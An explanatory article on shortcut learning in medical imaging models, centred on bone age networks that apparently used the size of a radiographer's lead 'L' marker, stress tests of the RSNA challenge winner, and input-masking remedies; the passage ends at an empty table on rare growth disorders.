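# Shortcut learning in medical imaging models: bone age estimation and other cases

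## What is a shortcut, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model predicts from something that goes along with the right answer in its data but is not evidence for that answer. In medical imaging, the answer is usually a diagnosis or a measurement, and the shortcut can be almost anything in the image, such as a lead letter that a radiographer laid beside a child's hand, a chest drain, or the noise of one manufacturer's scanner. Such a model can do very well in its developers' own tests and then fail at another hospital. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, consider the problem especially serious in medicine because doctors expect a model to work across institutions, populations and devices.

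### How developers train and test an image model

Most of these models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. The network takes the pixels of an image as input and returns either a score, such as the probability of pneumonia, or a quantity, such as bone age (a child's skeletal maturity, which doctors read from an X-ray of the hand and wrist and state as the age at which it is typical). Developers start with random values and a collection of images with labels, which are answers taken from radiologists, written reports or laboratory tests. For each image, the network produces a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the values slightly to reduce the loss. This process includes no description of what pneumonia looks like, so the network can learn to use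 any property of the images that lowers the loss.

A network can also lower the loss by memorising its training images, so developers use a held-out test, in which they split one collection at random, train on one part and measure performance on the other. Because the split is random, both parts share the same hospitals, machines and working habits. External validation uses images from hospitals, machines or periods that supplied no training data, so the images can differ from the training set in many ways. Castro, Walker and Glocker, in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), distinguish changes in the population, how common the disease is, how it appears in the body, how experts assign the labels, and how the images are acquired.

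Two measures are common in both sorts of test. Tests of diagnosis usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means that healthy cases tend to get the higher scores. Tests of bone age estimation use the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error regardless of direction. A model that reads three children as 10 months too old, 4 months too young and 1 month too old has a mean absolute error of 5 months. Neither measure shows how the model reached its answers.

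### Shortcuts, overfitting and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared in other positions, because it had learned location and not shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test with the same arrangement could have shown which one the network had learned.

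In medicine, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the data at hand because it relies on a cue that is not evidence for the medical question. The rule fails when the cue no longer goes along with the correct answer. A cue is any property of an image, medical or not, that a model can use to make a prediction. Relying on shortcuts is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to answer sums by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

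An overfitted model relies on accidental details of individual training images, such as a speck of dust on one film, and it scores worse on held-out images because those details do not recur there. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting by the fact that a shortcut still works on the held-out images. It does so because the random split that makes the test fair also puts the misleading regularity in both the training and held-out images.

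A confounder is a common cause that ties the cue to the label. For example, a referral hospital might receive the sickest patients and stamp its own tag on every film. The hospital is the confounder, the tag is the cue, and "tag means disease" is the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends keeping the word "confounder" for this causal sense, because many machine-learning papers use it for the cue itself. Müller and Berens still do so in an experiment on fluid around the lungs, where they call patient sex the confounder although it is the property the model might exploit. The survey adds that a shortcut can exist without a common cause. Chest drains, for instance, go with collapsed lungs because doctors insert them as treatment.

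### Two conditions for a shortcut

A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label in the training data and if the network can read it from the image. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, call these properties utility and detectability and measure each of them. Utility is the mutual information between the cue A and the label Y,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the cue. It is zero when the two are unrelated. For detectability they train a separate network to predict the cue from the image, and then calculate how much its predictions reveal about the cue beyond what the diagnosis already gives away.

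Without that last correction, a network can seem to detect an artefact that isn't there. Pavlak and colleagues labelled some of their skin images as having an artefact that did not exist, and gave the label to malignant lesions more often than to benign ones. Networks predicted the label well above chance simply by recognising malignancy. Once the calculation took the diagnosis into account, the apparent detectability vanished. They also added real noise to images and made it progressively fainter, past the point where people can perceive it. A network still picked out the noisy images perfectly at a standard deviation of 0.05 and with an AUROC of 0.71 at 0.01, and fell to about chance only at 0.001. A radiologist who sees nothing odd in the images has therefore not ruled out a cue that a network can detect.

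The two properties can come apart in real data. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, screened ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, for cues to malignancy:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

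The network could partly read skin colour, but skin colour carried no information about the label in this collection. Age carried some information but was hard to read. The year and the original height of the image were highly informative about the label and easy to read, even though the researchers had resized all the images beforehand. They suggest that such attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic. These results describe a risk in the dataset. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that being able to recover the scanner or the hospital from a model's internal representation does not show that the model relies on it.

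### A worked example

Suppose that half of 1,000 held-out images show a disease. A marker appears on 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones, and the training images have the same proportions. A model has learned only the rule "marker means disease". At a second hospital, staff put the marker on half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones.

| Images | With marker | Without marker | Rule correct |
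|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, 500 diseased | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Held-out test, 500 healthy | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Second hospital, 500 diseased | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Second hospital, 500 healthy | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The rule is right on 900 of the 1,000 held-out images (90% accuracy), and its AUROC is also 0.90. At the second hospital it is right on 500, no better than chance. The disease looks the same in both places and the model has not changed, but the marker's utility falls from about 0.53 bits (out of the one bit needed to settle the diagnosis) to zero.

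If a third hospital had the opposite habit and marked 10% of the diseased and 90% of the healthy images, the same rule would be right only 10% of the time. Pavlak and colleagues produced this effect with trained networks. They applied heavy image compression to 1,000 skin images, more often to malignant ones, and then tested on a set in which every benign image had the compression and no malignant one did. As they strengthened the link between compression and malignancy in training, performance on this reversed set fell rapidly below chance. They meant the test as a worst case, and few hospitals will resemble it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a gentler design. It adds faint noise or small squares to skin images and chest X-rays, with the cue tied to the label in training and balanced across the classes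 in the test.

The held-out images contain evidence against the rule, which misses all 50 diseased patients without a marker. But a single average over 1,000 images doesn't show this failure. A subgroup test would measure those 50 separately, but someone must first suspect the marker and record which images have it.

External validation helps only where the link differs between hospitals. If the second hospital had shared the first one's practices, the accuracy there would have been 90% again. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the same shortcut may be present in both internal and external data, so an external test alone may not expose it. A drop in performance does not prove a shortcut either, since the patients or the labelling may also have changed.

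### Why training favours the easy cue

Suppose that the invented disease also leaves a real but subtle sign, which the network reads correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the marker. When the sign and the marker disagree, the marker is more likely to be right (odds of nine to one against four to one), so the most accurate rule always follows the marker, and the sign never changes a decision. The sign would still have some influence on the model's confidence, because common loss functions also reward well-judged probabilities.

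*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that networks can rely on a less predictive cue over a more predictive one if it is easier to extract. In its artificial data, one feature indicated the class correctly 90% of the time, and another did so only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than a statistically optimal classifier would have, and this bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of the usual nonlinear kind was enough to produce it. In a version with pictures of two coloured shapes, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the class.

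Hermann and colleagues found that a cue's strength, as well as its size, can make it easy for a model to pick up. This may be why a small lead letter, among the whitest things on an X-ray, can compete with the diffuse shadow of a disease. That explanation is an inference from artificial data, and they did not test it on radiographs.

Geirhos and colleagues look for the causes of shortcut learning in the training procedure. Once a network has found a simple predictor, the most common loss function for classification provides little further training signal, and standard optimisation methods tend to find simple functions anyway. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that networks tend to take the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. This fits medicine rather well, since tumours vary much more between patients than printed labels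 do. The survey also cites work in which networks took shortcuts that were not inherently easier to learn, so ease of learning cannot be the whole explanation. More data of the same sort would not help, because a hundred thousand images with the proportions of the worked example would teach the same rule.

### Four kinds of cue

Traces of care are things that doctors leave in or on a patient because they have treated or suspect a disease. They include chest drains, surgical clips and the ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the ink among documented examples. Marks and text come from the people who make and file the image, and include letters for left and right, hospital tags and written annotations. Anyone can see both kinds of cue, at least once they know where to look.

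Site and machine signatures are harder to spot than printed marks because they can lie across the whole image, with no outline to draw a box around. They include scanner noise, resolution, compression and the processing that a manufacturer's software applies. Like printed marks, they are acquisition artefacts, which are traces of how, where or with what equipment an image was made.

Some shortcuts rely on patient attributes, namely age, sex and race. *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that models are remarkably good at detecting all three from medical images, so a model can use them even if nobody enters them as data. These cues are the hardest to judge because a patient's age, unlike a hospital's tag, may be a legitimate part of a diagnosis.

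These kinds can overlap. Banerjee and colleagues mention the markers on X-rays from portable machines in intensive care. Such a marker is a piece of text, but it appears because the patient was too ill to go to the X-ray department, so a model that uses it also uses information about the patient's care.

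## How did a bone age model come to use a lead marker?

When radiographers X-ray a child's left hand, they often lay a small lead letter "L" beside it to record the side. In 2023, a research group in Berlin reported that networks it had trained to estimate bone age were using this letter. The same letter can serve for a toddler and a teenager, but its size in the image depends on the size of the hand next to it, which is probably why the networks used it.

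### What doctors read from the hand

The bones of the hand and wrist mature in a fairly regular order, so doctors can estimate bone age from a single X-ray. *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment* (Lee, Tajmir and colleagues, 2017) lists the evidence for bone age: the width of the ends of the finger bones relative to their shafts, the appearance of the small wrist bones, and whether the ends of the two forearm bones have fused with their shafts. It explicitly excludes the hand's overall shape.

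A large gap between bone age and actual age can point to a hormonal or metabolic disorder. The timing of hormone treatment or orthopaedic surgery can also depend on bone age (Rassmann, Keller and colleagues, 2023, *Deeplasia*). Doctors use it to help predict adult height, and forensic examiners use it to help estimate the age of undocumented minors (Castillo Pinto, 2026, *BoneAgeTW2*).

Most doctors use one of two manual methods. In the Greulich-Pyle method, they compare the child's X-ray with an atlas of standard images and pick the closest match. The atlas dates from 1950, and its images come from a study of children in Ohio between 1931 and 1942. In the Tanner-Whitehouse method (its second version is known as TW2), the doctor gives each of 20 bones a lettered stage of maturity. Published tables turn the stages into points, and separate curves for boys and girls convert the total into a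 bone age. This takes longer, about 10 to 20 minutes per child by Castillo Pinto's estimate. With either method, two doctors can reach noticeably different bone ages for the same hand.

Hand size is a poor substitute for these signs in the children who have the test. At the Boston hospital where Lee and colleagues worked, doctors ordered it overwhelmingly for short stature, delayed puberty and abnormally early puberty. In such children, size, age and skeletal maturity may well not match, and the doctor wants to know how large the mismatch is.

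### The competition images

In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a public competition in bone age estimation. The organisers supplied 14,236 hand X-rays: 12,611 for training, 1,425 for validation (tuning and comparing models during development) and 200 for the final test. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018) reports that the five best entries had mean absolute errors between 4.2 and 4.5 months. Rassmann and colleagues put the error of individual human readers on these images at roughly 4.8 to 7.0 months.

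The training and validation images came from two children's hospitals, one in Colorado and one at Stanford. Each label combines six readings by the Greulich-Pyle method: one from the original clinic, a second by the same reader at least a year later, and four independent readings. All 200 images in the held-out test set came from the Stanford hospital. RSNA still offers the images for research and other non-commercial use, and most later work on automated bone age estimation relies on them.

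Hospital image files usually record how many millimetres each pixel covers. The competition's public images are ordinary PNG files without that information, as *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues, 2025) points out. A network given one of these images therefore has no direct way to tell a small hand from a large one.

### The letter as a ruler

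In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) tested a procedure for finding and correcting shortcuts on images of skin lesions and on the RSNA hand X-rays. They divided the 12,611 RSNA training images into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Their networks sorted the hands into five bone age classes (0–46, 47–91, 92–137, 138–182 and 183–228 months) instead of estimating an age in months. The researchers trained three standard image networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, starting from weights learned from other images.

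Pahde and colleagues then used an explanation method to find which parts of an image the networks' internal features responded to. One feature responded to the lead "L". A second method, which groups similar explanations and looks for outlying groups, did not reveal the letter. They noticed that the letter looks larger on the X-rays of younger children, because all the hands in the collection are scaled to a similar size. They concluded that a network could estimate bone age from the letter's relative size instead of from the bones.

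Some invented figures make the geometry clear. Suppose that the lead letter is 12 mm tall, and that the stored image covers a field 120 mm tall for a toddler and 220 mm tall for a teenager. After the software has shrunk both images to 224 pixels, the height of the letter is

letter height in pixels = 224 × letter height in mm ÷ field height in mm.

This gives 224 × 12 ÷ 120 = 22.4 pixels for the toddler and 224 × 12 ÷ 220 = 12.2 pixels for the teenager. The comparison below assumes that the hand fills 80% of the field in both pictures.

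| Illustrative figures | Toddler | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Height of field | 120 mm | 220 mm |
| Real length of hand | 96 mm | 176 mm |
| Hand in the image | 179 pixels | 179 pixels |
| 12 mm letter in the image | 22 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 1 mm gap between bone end and shaft | 1.9 pixels | 1.0 pixel |

The two hands are now the same length on the screen, although one is almost twice as long in reality. Scaling has removed the size difference between the hands and made the letters differ in size instead. A person who knew that the letter was 12 mm tall could calculate the size of the field from it, but a network only has to learn that large letters go with the lower classes.

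The letter is therefore both useful and easy to detect. It can predict the class because children's hands grow as their bones mature, and it covers many pixels even on the teenager's film. The 1 mm gap in the bone, which a doctor would look at, has shrunk to a pixel or two. Lee and colleagues shrank their images to the same 224 pixels and expected finer images to improve their results. The broad classes probably encourage the shortcut too. Each spans nearly four years, so a rough idea of hand size could sort many children correctly, but it would help much less in estimating bone age to within four or five months.

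The real link between letter height and bone age is certainly looser than in the table. Different departments may use letters of different sizes, and Lee and colleagues found side markers on only some of the X-rays from their hospital. The hands in the RSNA images also don't line up exactly, so Iglovikov, Rakhlin and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Bone Age Assessment Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had to rotate, shift and zoom them to a common position and size. Pahde and colleagues cite the competition's paper for the scaling but don't measure the link, so its strength remains unknown.

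### How much the letter mattered

Pahde and colleagues measured the networks' reliance on the letter in two ways. First, they used heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that an explanation method credits for a prediction, to calculate artefact relevance. This is the share of the credit that falls on a non-medical object, here the letter. Second, they made a poisoned test set, which is a set of test images with the suspected cue pasted in. They cut the letters from randomly chosen X-rays, so a teenager's hand might receive a letter from a toddler's film.

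For comparison, the researchers also created an artificial shortcut. They wrote the words "Clever Hans" at random sizes, positions and angles on half of the images in the youngest class and on no others, then trained a separate set of networks on the altered dataset. In the poisoned test for these networks, every image had the words on it.

The table gives the results before any correction. The researchers had given the final layers ten more rounds of ordinary training to make the comparison with corrected networks fair. Accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly. F1 combines how many of a class's images the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

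| Network and cue | Artefact relevance | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, poisoned | F1, original | F1, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, lead letter | 29.6% | 78.6% | 62.2% | 76.6% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18, lead letter | 23.3% | 75.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, lead letter | 35.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| VGG-16, planted words | 57.5% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 82.3% | 16.2% |
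| ResNet-18, planted words | 38.4% | 79.2% | 64.9% | 80.1% | 51.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, planted words | 69.1% | 81.4% | 60.3% | 81.6% | 49.4% |

With the lead letter, VGG-16 lost 16.4 percentage points of accuracy, ResNet-18 lost 9.3 and EfficientNet-B0 lost 4.5. These are substantial losses for an object unrelated to the bones. All three networks still classified most of the poisoned images correctly, so they must also have learned a good deal about the hands.

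The planted words reduced VGG-16's accuracy far more, to 13.6%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. In training, the words had appeared only on the youngest hands, so predicting the youngest class whenever they appeared was always correct there but wrong for every older child in the poisoned test. On the original held-out images, this network scored 80.3%, slightly more than the VGG-16 trained without planted words, so testing on those images would not have revealed the problem.

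VGG-16 was the extreme case, however. The other two networks were trained on images with the same planted words and still classified 60% or more of the poisoned images correctly. The planted words also pointed to a single class with certainty, whereas the size of a lead letter gives a rough indication across all five classes.

### Is it really the size?

The heatmaps highlight the letter, pasting in letters lowers the model's accuracy, and the geometry could explain why the letter would be informative. All three support the shortcut explanation, but each leaves some room for doubt.

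Pahde and colleagues warn that a pasted object may cover medically informative parts of the image, which limits any comparison between poisoned and original results. A letter that lands on the wrist bones could cause a mistake even in a network that ignores letters. A control with blank patches of the same size in the same places would show how much of the loss comes from covered bone, but they report none. EfficientNet-B0 lost only 4.5 points in total, so covered bone is unlikely to have lowered its score by much more than that. VGG-16 lost nearly four times as much in the same kind of test, and covered bone could explain all of that loss only if VGG-16 were far more sensitive to missing bone.

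*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) uses a design that avoids covering any bone. The researchers planted an artificial signal in RSNA training images of children in early and middle puberty but left the test images untouched. A network that had learned to depend on the signal should then fail on test images of that class because the signal is missing, even though every bone is still visible. This design works for a planted signal but cannot be copied directly for the lead letter, which is already on many of the real images.

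Artefact relevance has a different weakness: it describes how an explanation method assigns credit and does not measure what would happen if the letter changed. In the table, EfficientNet-B0 had the highest relevance on the lead letter but lost the least accuracy. With the planted words it again had the highest relevance, but VGG-16 lost three times as much accuracy. Lee and colleagues were similarly cautious about their own bone age model, acknowledging that although its maps highlighted the regions that doctors look at, the network might be using unknown features in those regions.

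The role of size is the least certain part of the explanation. A network could also respond to a letter's presence, position or style. For example, if the Colorado and Stanford hospitals used different letters and saw children of somewhat different ages, the letter would indicate the hospital and therefore give a clue to age. Pasting in random letters would mislead a network that used this clue as well as one that used size. Size is the more plausible explanation because it follows from how the images were prepared and requires no further coincidence, but the published results do not distinguish between the two.

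Removing the letters could test how much they affect a model's estimates. Matsuoka and colleagues did this with the 200 test images from the competition, though for a different purpose. They prompted gpt-image-1, an image generator from OpenAI, to remove labels and other marks outside the hand while preserving the anatomy, and made three edited versions of each X-ray. The mean absolute error of their bone age model rose from 6.26 to 30.11 months, but the generator had also altered the bones. In the edited images, some growth plates, the bands of cartilage where bones lengthen, had fused, and some centres of bone had appeared too early. The hands therefore looked more mature, and the model overestimated bone age by 28 months on average. Because the letters and the bones changed together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing the letters.

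A direct test would change only the size of the letter. A researcher could take an X-ray with a letter in an empty corner, erase the letter, and paste it back in the same place at heights of, say, 10, 14, 18 and 22 pixels. If the network uses size, its prediction should move towards younger classes as the letter grows, whereas if it only uses the presence of a letter, the prediction should stay about the same. Repeating the series with a plain white square would show whether the shape of the letter matters. For a model that predicts in months, the effect could be measured in months of bone age per pixel of letter height.

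A test of whether the marker's size affects the model's estimates would be easy to run, but a published one is hard to find. The closest is described in AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI*, a news report on a stress test of the model that won the RSNA competition. Among other alterations, the researchers added a standard side marker to images, which tests whether an extra marker affects the estimates but not whether the marker's size does.

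A model can estimate bone age well without the letter. Rassmann and colleagues blacked out everything except the hand before training their own system, and its error on the RSNA test set was 3.87 months, slightly lower than the best result in the competition. The networks in *Reveal to Revise* were given images that also included the letter, and nothing in their training discouraged them from using it.

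### Which children would the shortcut misjudge?

These networks were research models for testing correction methods, and there is no indication that any hospital used them on patients. The finding is also weak evidence about products that work differently. One such product is BoneXpert, commercial software approved for clinical use in Europe. Lee and colleagues describe it as locating individual bones and deriving the bone age from their shape, brightness and texture. Its training data also covered a wider range of children. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* lists the RSNA images, along with 6,743 images from 1,197 children with short stature and smaller collections from children with early puberty or a hereditary disorder of the adrenal glands. A separate test would be needed to find out whether a lead letter can influence such a product.

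If a model did rely on the letter, it would be judging bone age by hand size. That would give roughly the right answer for most children, because a small hand usually has immature bones. The errors would be concentrated among children whose bones are more or less mature than their hand size suggests.

A 14-year-old girl with achondroplasia, a genetic disorder that causes short limbs, might have a hand 120 mm long, imaged in a field of 150 mm. The same 12 mm letter would then be about 18 pixels tall in the shrunken image, closer to the toddler's 22 than to the other teenager's 12. A network that relied on the letter's size would put her in too young a class even if her bones were nearly mature, and her doctor might expect her to keep growing for longer than she will. For a boy with large hands and delayed bones, the letter would be small and the estimate too old, so the result might not show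 the delay that the test was meant to detect.

Both errors pull the estimate towards the usual bone age for a hand of that size. A model that relied only partly on the letter would make smaller errors in the same direction. This hardly matters for a healthy child, but doctors order the test mainly for children who may not be growing normally.

Such failures would barely change the average error on the RSNA images. Rassmann and colleagues report that only 0.21% of the images, about 30 of 14,236, come from children with a reported skeletal dysplasia (a genetic disorder of bone growth). They tested their own system on 568 X-rays from 189 children with confirmed genetic disorders of this kind and found a mean absolute error of 5.84 months. The error was 7.3 months for the 25 images of children with achondroplasia. Their system's input did not include the letters, so these figures cannot show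 how a network that relied on the letters would have done, but they do show that researchers can assemble a test on such patients.

It is difficult to find other children in the public data whose size, age and maturity don't match. The validation set doesn't include the children's actual ages (RSNA, 2025), so nobody can identify those whose bones are far more or less mature than expected for their age. The images also have no scale, so a researcher would have to measure the hands against the lead letter to find unusually small ones.

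## What else outside the bones can change a bone age estimate?

Two X-rays of the same hand can show identical bones but differ in orientation, brightness, sharpness or the objects beside the hand. A doctor should read the same bone age from both. Researchers can check whether a model does too by altering a stored image and running the model on it again, which they call stress testing.

### Stress-testing the competition winner

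A group at the University of Maryland stress-tested 16Bit's model, which won the 2017 RSNA competition, and published the full study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025) describes the version the group tested in December 2021. Users uploaded a hand X-ray to a browser application and entered the child's sex, and the application returned an estimate within minutes.

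The group used 1,425 images from the competition's validation set and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a Los Angeles collection not used to develop the model. They altered the images in seven ways: rotating them, flipping them, changing the brightness, contrast or resolution, swapping black and white, and adding a side marker. On the unaltered images, the model's error did not differ significantly between the two collections, so the model would have passed an ordinary external validation.

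Turning the images upside down raised the mean absolute error from 6.9 to 45.2 months, according to AuntMinnie, which covered an early presentation of the results in 2022. The average estimate fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months, so most of the error came from underestimates.

The researchers also counted clinically significant errors, those that would change the diagnosis. They classed a child's development as delayed or advanced if the bone age was more than two standard deviations from the norm for the child's actual age. The competition images don't include actual ages, so this analysis covered only the external collection, where turning the images upside down produced 30% more such errors. The 57% figure for clinically significant errors in Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* is a share of the image changes tested, though the article presents it as a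 share of the model's readings.

*Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the full study, reports that 15 of 21 specific image changes significantly increased the error. Horizontal flips, contrast adjustments and an added "L" did not significantly change the error on the competition images but did increase it on the external ones.

The result for the "L" is the most relevant to the lead-letter shortcut, but the evidence is mixed because the marker was the only kind of change without a significant effect in the 2022 results. With more than a thousand images, even a small increase in error can be statistically significant, and an average error doesn't show whether the estimates rose or fell. If the model used the letter as a ruler, adding a letter of one fixed size should pull estimates towards the age that goes with that size, so they would rise for young children and fall for teenagers.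 The average change in each age group, including its direction, would reveal such a pattern.

At the 2022 presentation, a 16Bit representative asked how often such changes occur in practice. Santomartino agreed that some were extreme, but said that rotated and oversaturated images are not uncommon and that milder changes had also affected both the error and the diagnosis. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applies each change at six levels of severity, which shows how much an image can change before a model fails. It also recommends choosing changes that suit the task. For example, a mirrored left hand looks like an ordinary right hand, but a mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

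The test may have been too harsh because the researchers did not check the quality of every altered image, whereas hospital staff might well turn an upside-down X-ray before using it. But everyday images vary more than those in the two carefully curated collections, so the test may also have been too lenient. The results also apply only to the version tested. 16Bit later moved the model to a paid platform, and the study does not show how the current product behaves.

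### Why fragility is not a shortcut

Orientation could be a shortcut only if it predicted bone age in the training images. Radiographers normally present the hand with the fingers pointing up, whatever the child's age, so orientation carries almost no information about bone age. The 16Bit model probably learned to recognise upright bones, rather than to link orientation with age, and then failed on images unlike those in its training. This is fragility, a sensitivity to a harmless change that did not help the model predict the answer in training.

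A network whose estimates change with brightness could be using brightness as a shortcut, or it could be fragile. Suppose one hospital's software made brighter images and that hospital treated younger children. Brightness would then predict bone age, and a network could exploit it. To find out, a researcher would first measure whether brightness correlates with bone age in the training data, and then check whether brightening an image lowers the estimate, as it would if the network used this shortcut. Errors in both directions without a pattern would suggest fragility.

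A remedy for fragility may not remove a shortcut. Developers can often reduce fragility by training the network on copies of the images with varied angles and brightness. Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024), in *Iterations on a Classic*, cite the competition winner's poor results in stress tests as their reason for training a model that should cope better with varied clinical images. Random changes in brightness during training would also weaken a shortcut based on brightness. But rotating or zooming an X-ray leaves the relative size of the lead letter and the hand unchanged, so a network could still use the letter to estimate the hand's size.

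### Why the label-removal experiment cannot settle the question

Matsuoka and colleagues had an image generator remove the labels from X-rays, and their model's error rose sharply. This does not prove that the model depends on labels, because the generator was also free to redraw the hand. The researchers submitted each image with a mask that made the whole picture editable, and their prompt asked the generator to "enhance" the X-ray as well as remove labels. Their abstract says the edits were confined to non-diagnostic regions, but the fused growth plates they report contradict this.

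Their other results also suggest that the error came mainly from changes to the bones. The same prompt produced all three edited versions of each X-ray, yet the bone age estimates for the three versions had an average standard deviation of 8.8 months. If the missing labels were the main cause of the error, three versions without labels should have produced similar estimates. A second model, which predicted the child's sex, misclassified 12 of the 100 girls from the original images and 85 from the edited ones.

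The generator shifted the age estimates by different amounts for different hands. When the researchers fitted a straight line to correct the estimates, the average bias disappeared, but the mean absolute error was still 19.55 months, about three times the error on the unedited images.

Even if a label was erased perfectly, removing it might have changed the size of the hand in the picture. The bone age model's software first crops each image to its nonzero pixels, so removing a label near the edge could change the crop. A cleaner experiment would fix the crop, have the generator fill only the small area under the label, and copy every other pixel from the original. Filling an equally large patch of empty background would control for the effect of the editing itself.

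### Limiting what the model can see

Developers can also hide everything around the hand before a model estimates bone age. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fully Automated Bone Age Assessment on Large-Scale Hand X-Ray Dataset* to remove objects that might mislead training. They used a U-Net, a network that decides whether each pixel belongs to the hand. To reduce the number of hands people had to outline, they trained several of these networks together and selected the images on which the networks' internal features differed most. After people had outlined 300 hands, the system could produce masks for all 12,611 training images from the competition.

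Its masks reached a Dice score of 0.95 on images with hand-drawn outlines. The Dice score is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 means perfect agreement. The complete system had errors of 6.96 months for boys and 7.35 for girls, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the mask.

A mask removes a letter in the corner but leaves the image's brightness and sharpness, any object that overlaps the hand, and the hand's overall shape, which doctors do not use to judge bone age. Some developers therefore limit the input further, to the bones themselves. Iglovikov and colleagues found that a model's error was about 10–15% higher when it used only the small wrist bones, or only the bones of the palm and the first finger segments, than when it used the whole hand. In *Automated Skeletal Bone Age Assessment with Two-Stage Convolutional Transformer Network*,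 by contrast, 18 separate regions gave better results than the whole image. Hiding the surroundings therefore does not have to reduce accuracy if the remaining regions cover enough of the hand.

BoneXpert estimates a separate bone age for each bone. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, whose authors include a member of the company behind the software, explains how version 3 checks its own work. It first rejects any bone whose shape or density looks unlike the bones on which the developers trained its bone-finding model. It then compares each remaining bone's age with the average for the hand's tubular bones (those of the fingers, palm and forearm) and rejects a bone that differs by more than a set limit. For an average bone age of *a* years, the limit is

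limit in years = 1.2 + 1.2 × a ÷ 7 for a below 7, and 2.4 for a of 7 or more.

In a hand with an average bone age of 10, for example, the software would discard a finger bone that looked 13. If fewer than eight bones remain, it gives no bone age. It also rejects images that are too blurred or too heavily sharpened, and images of nearly mature hands in which it cannot use the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side. Of the 14,036 competition images in the study, it rejected 59 (0.4%) for having too few usable bones, 80 for excessive sharpening and 4 because it could not use the radius.

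This design gives a letter in the corner little opportunity to affect the estimate. However, the comparison between bones can miss a property of the whole image, such as one manufacturer's processing, because it could shift every bone's age by a similar amount. The sharpness limits guard against one such property. The checks also leave some of the children with the most unusual skeletons without an automatic estimate, since many of the 59 hands had clearly abnormal bones. A doctor must read these children's X-rays.

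Not every newer model restricts its input. Microsoft trained MedImageInsight, a general medical image model, on 3.7 million images of many kinds. To estimate bone age, it scores how well an X-ray matches text descriptions of six-month age bands, then averages the bands, weighted by those scores. Its image preparation only resizes the X-ray and adjusts pixel brightness, so a lead letter stays in view. The model may not use the letter, but a stress test with markers of different sizes would be as relevant for it as for the older networks.

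### Children with unusual growth

Skaf, Fardipour and colleagues (2026), in *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, tested Deeplasia, the hand-masking system by Rassmann and colleagues, on many children whose size and maturity may not match. They collected 950 X-rays from children with hormonal or genetic growth disorders, and 186 from patients with lysosomal storage disorders, in which cells cannot break down certain substances. The mean absolute error was 5.95 months in the first group and 7.13 in the second. Results varied considerably between conditions:

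| Condition | Images | Mean absolute error | Within 12 months of the readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
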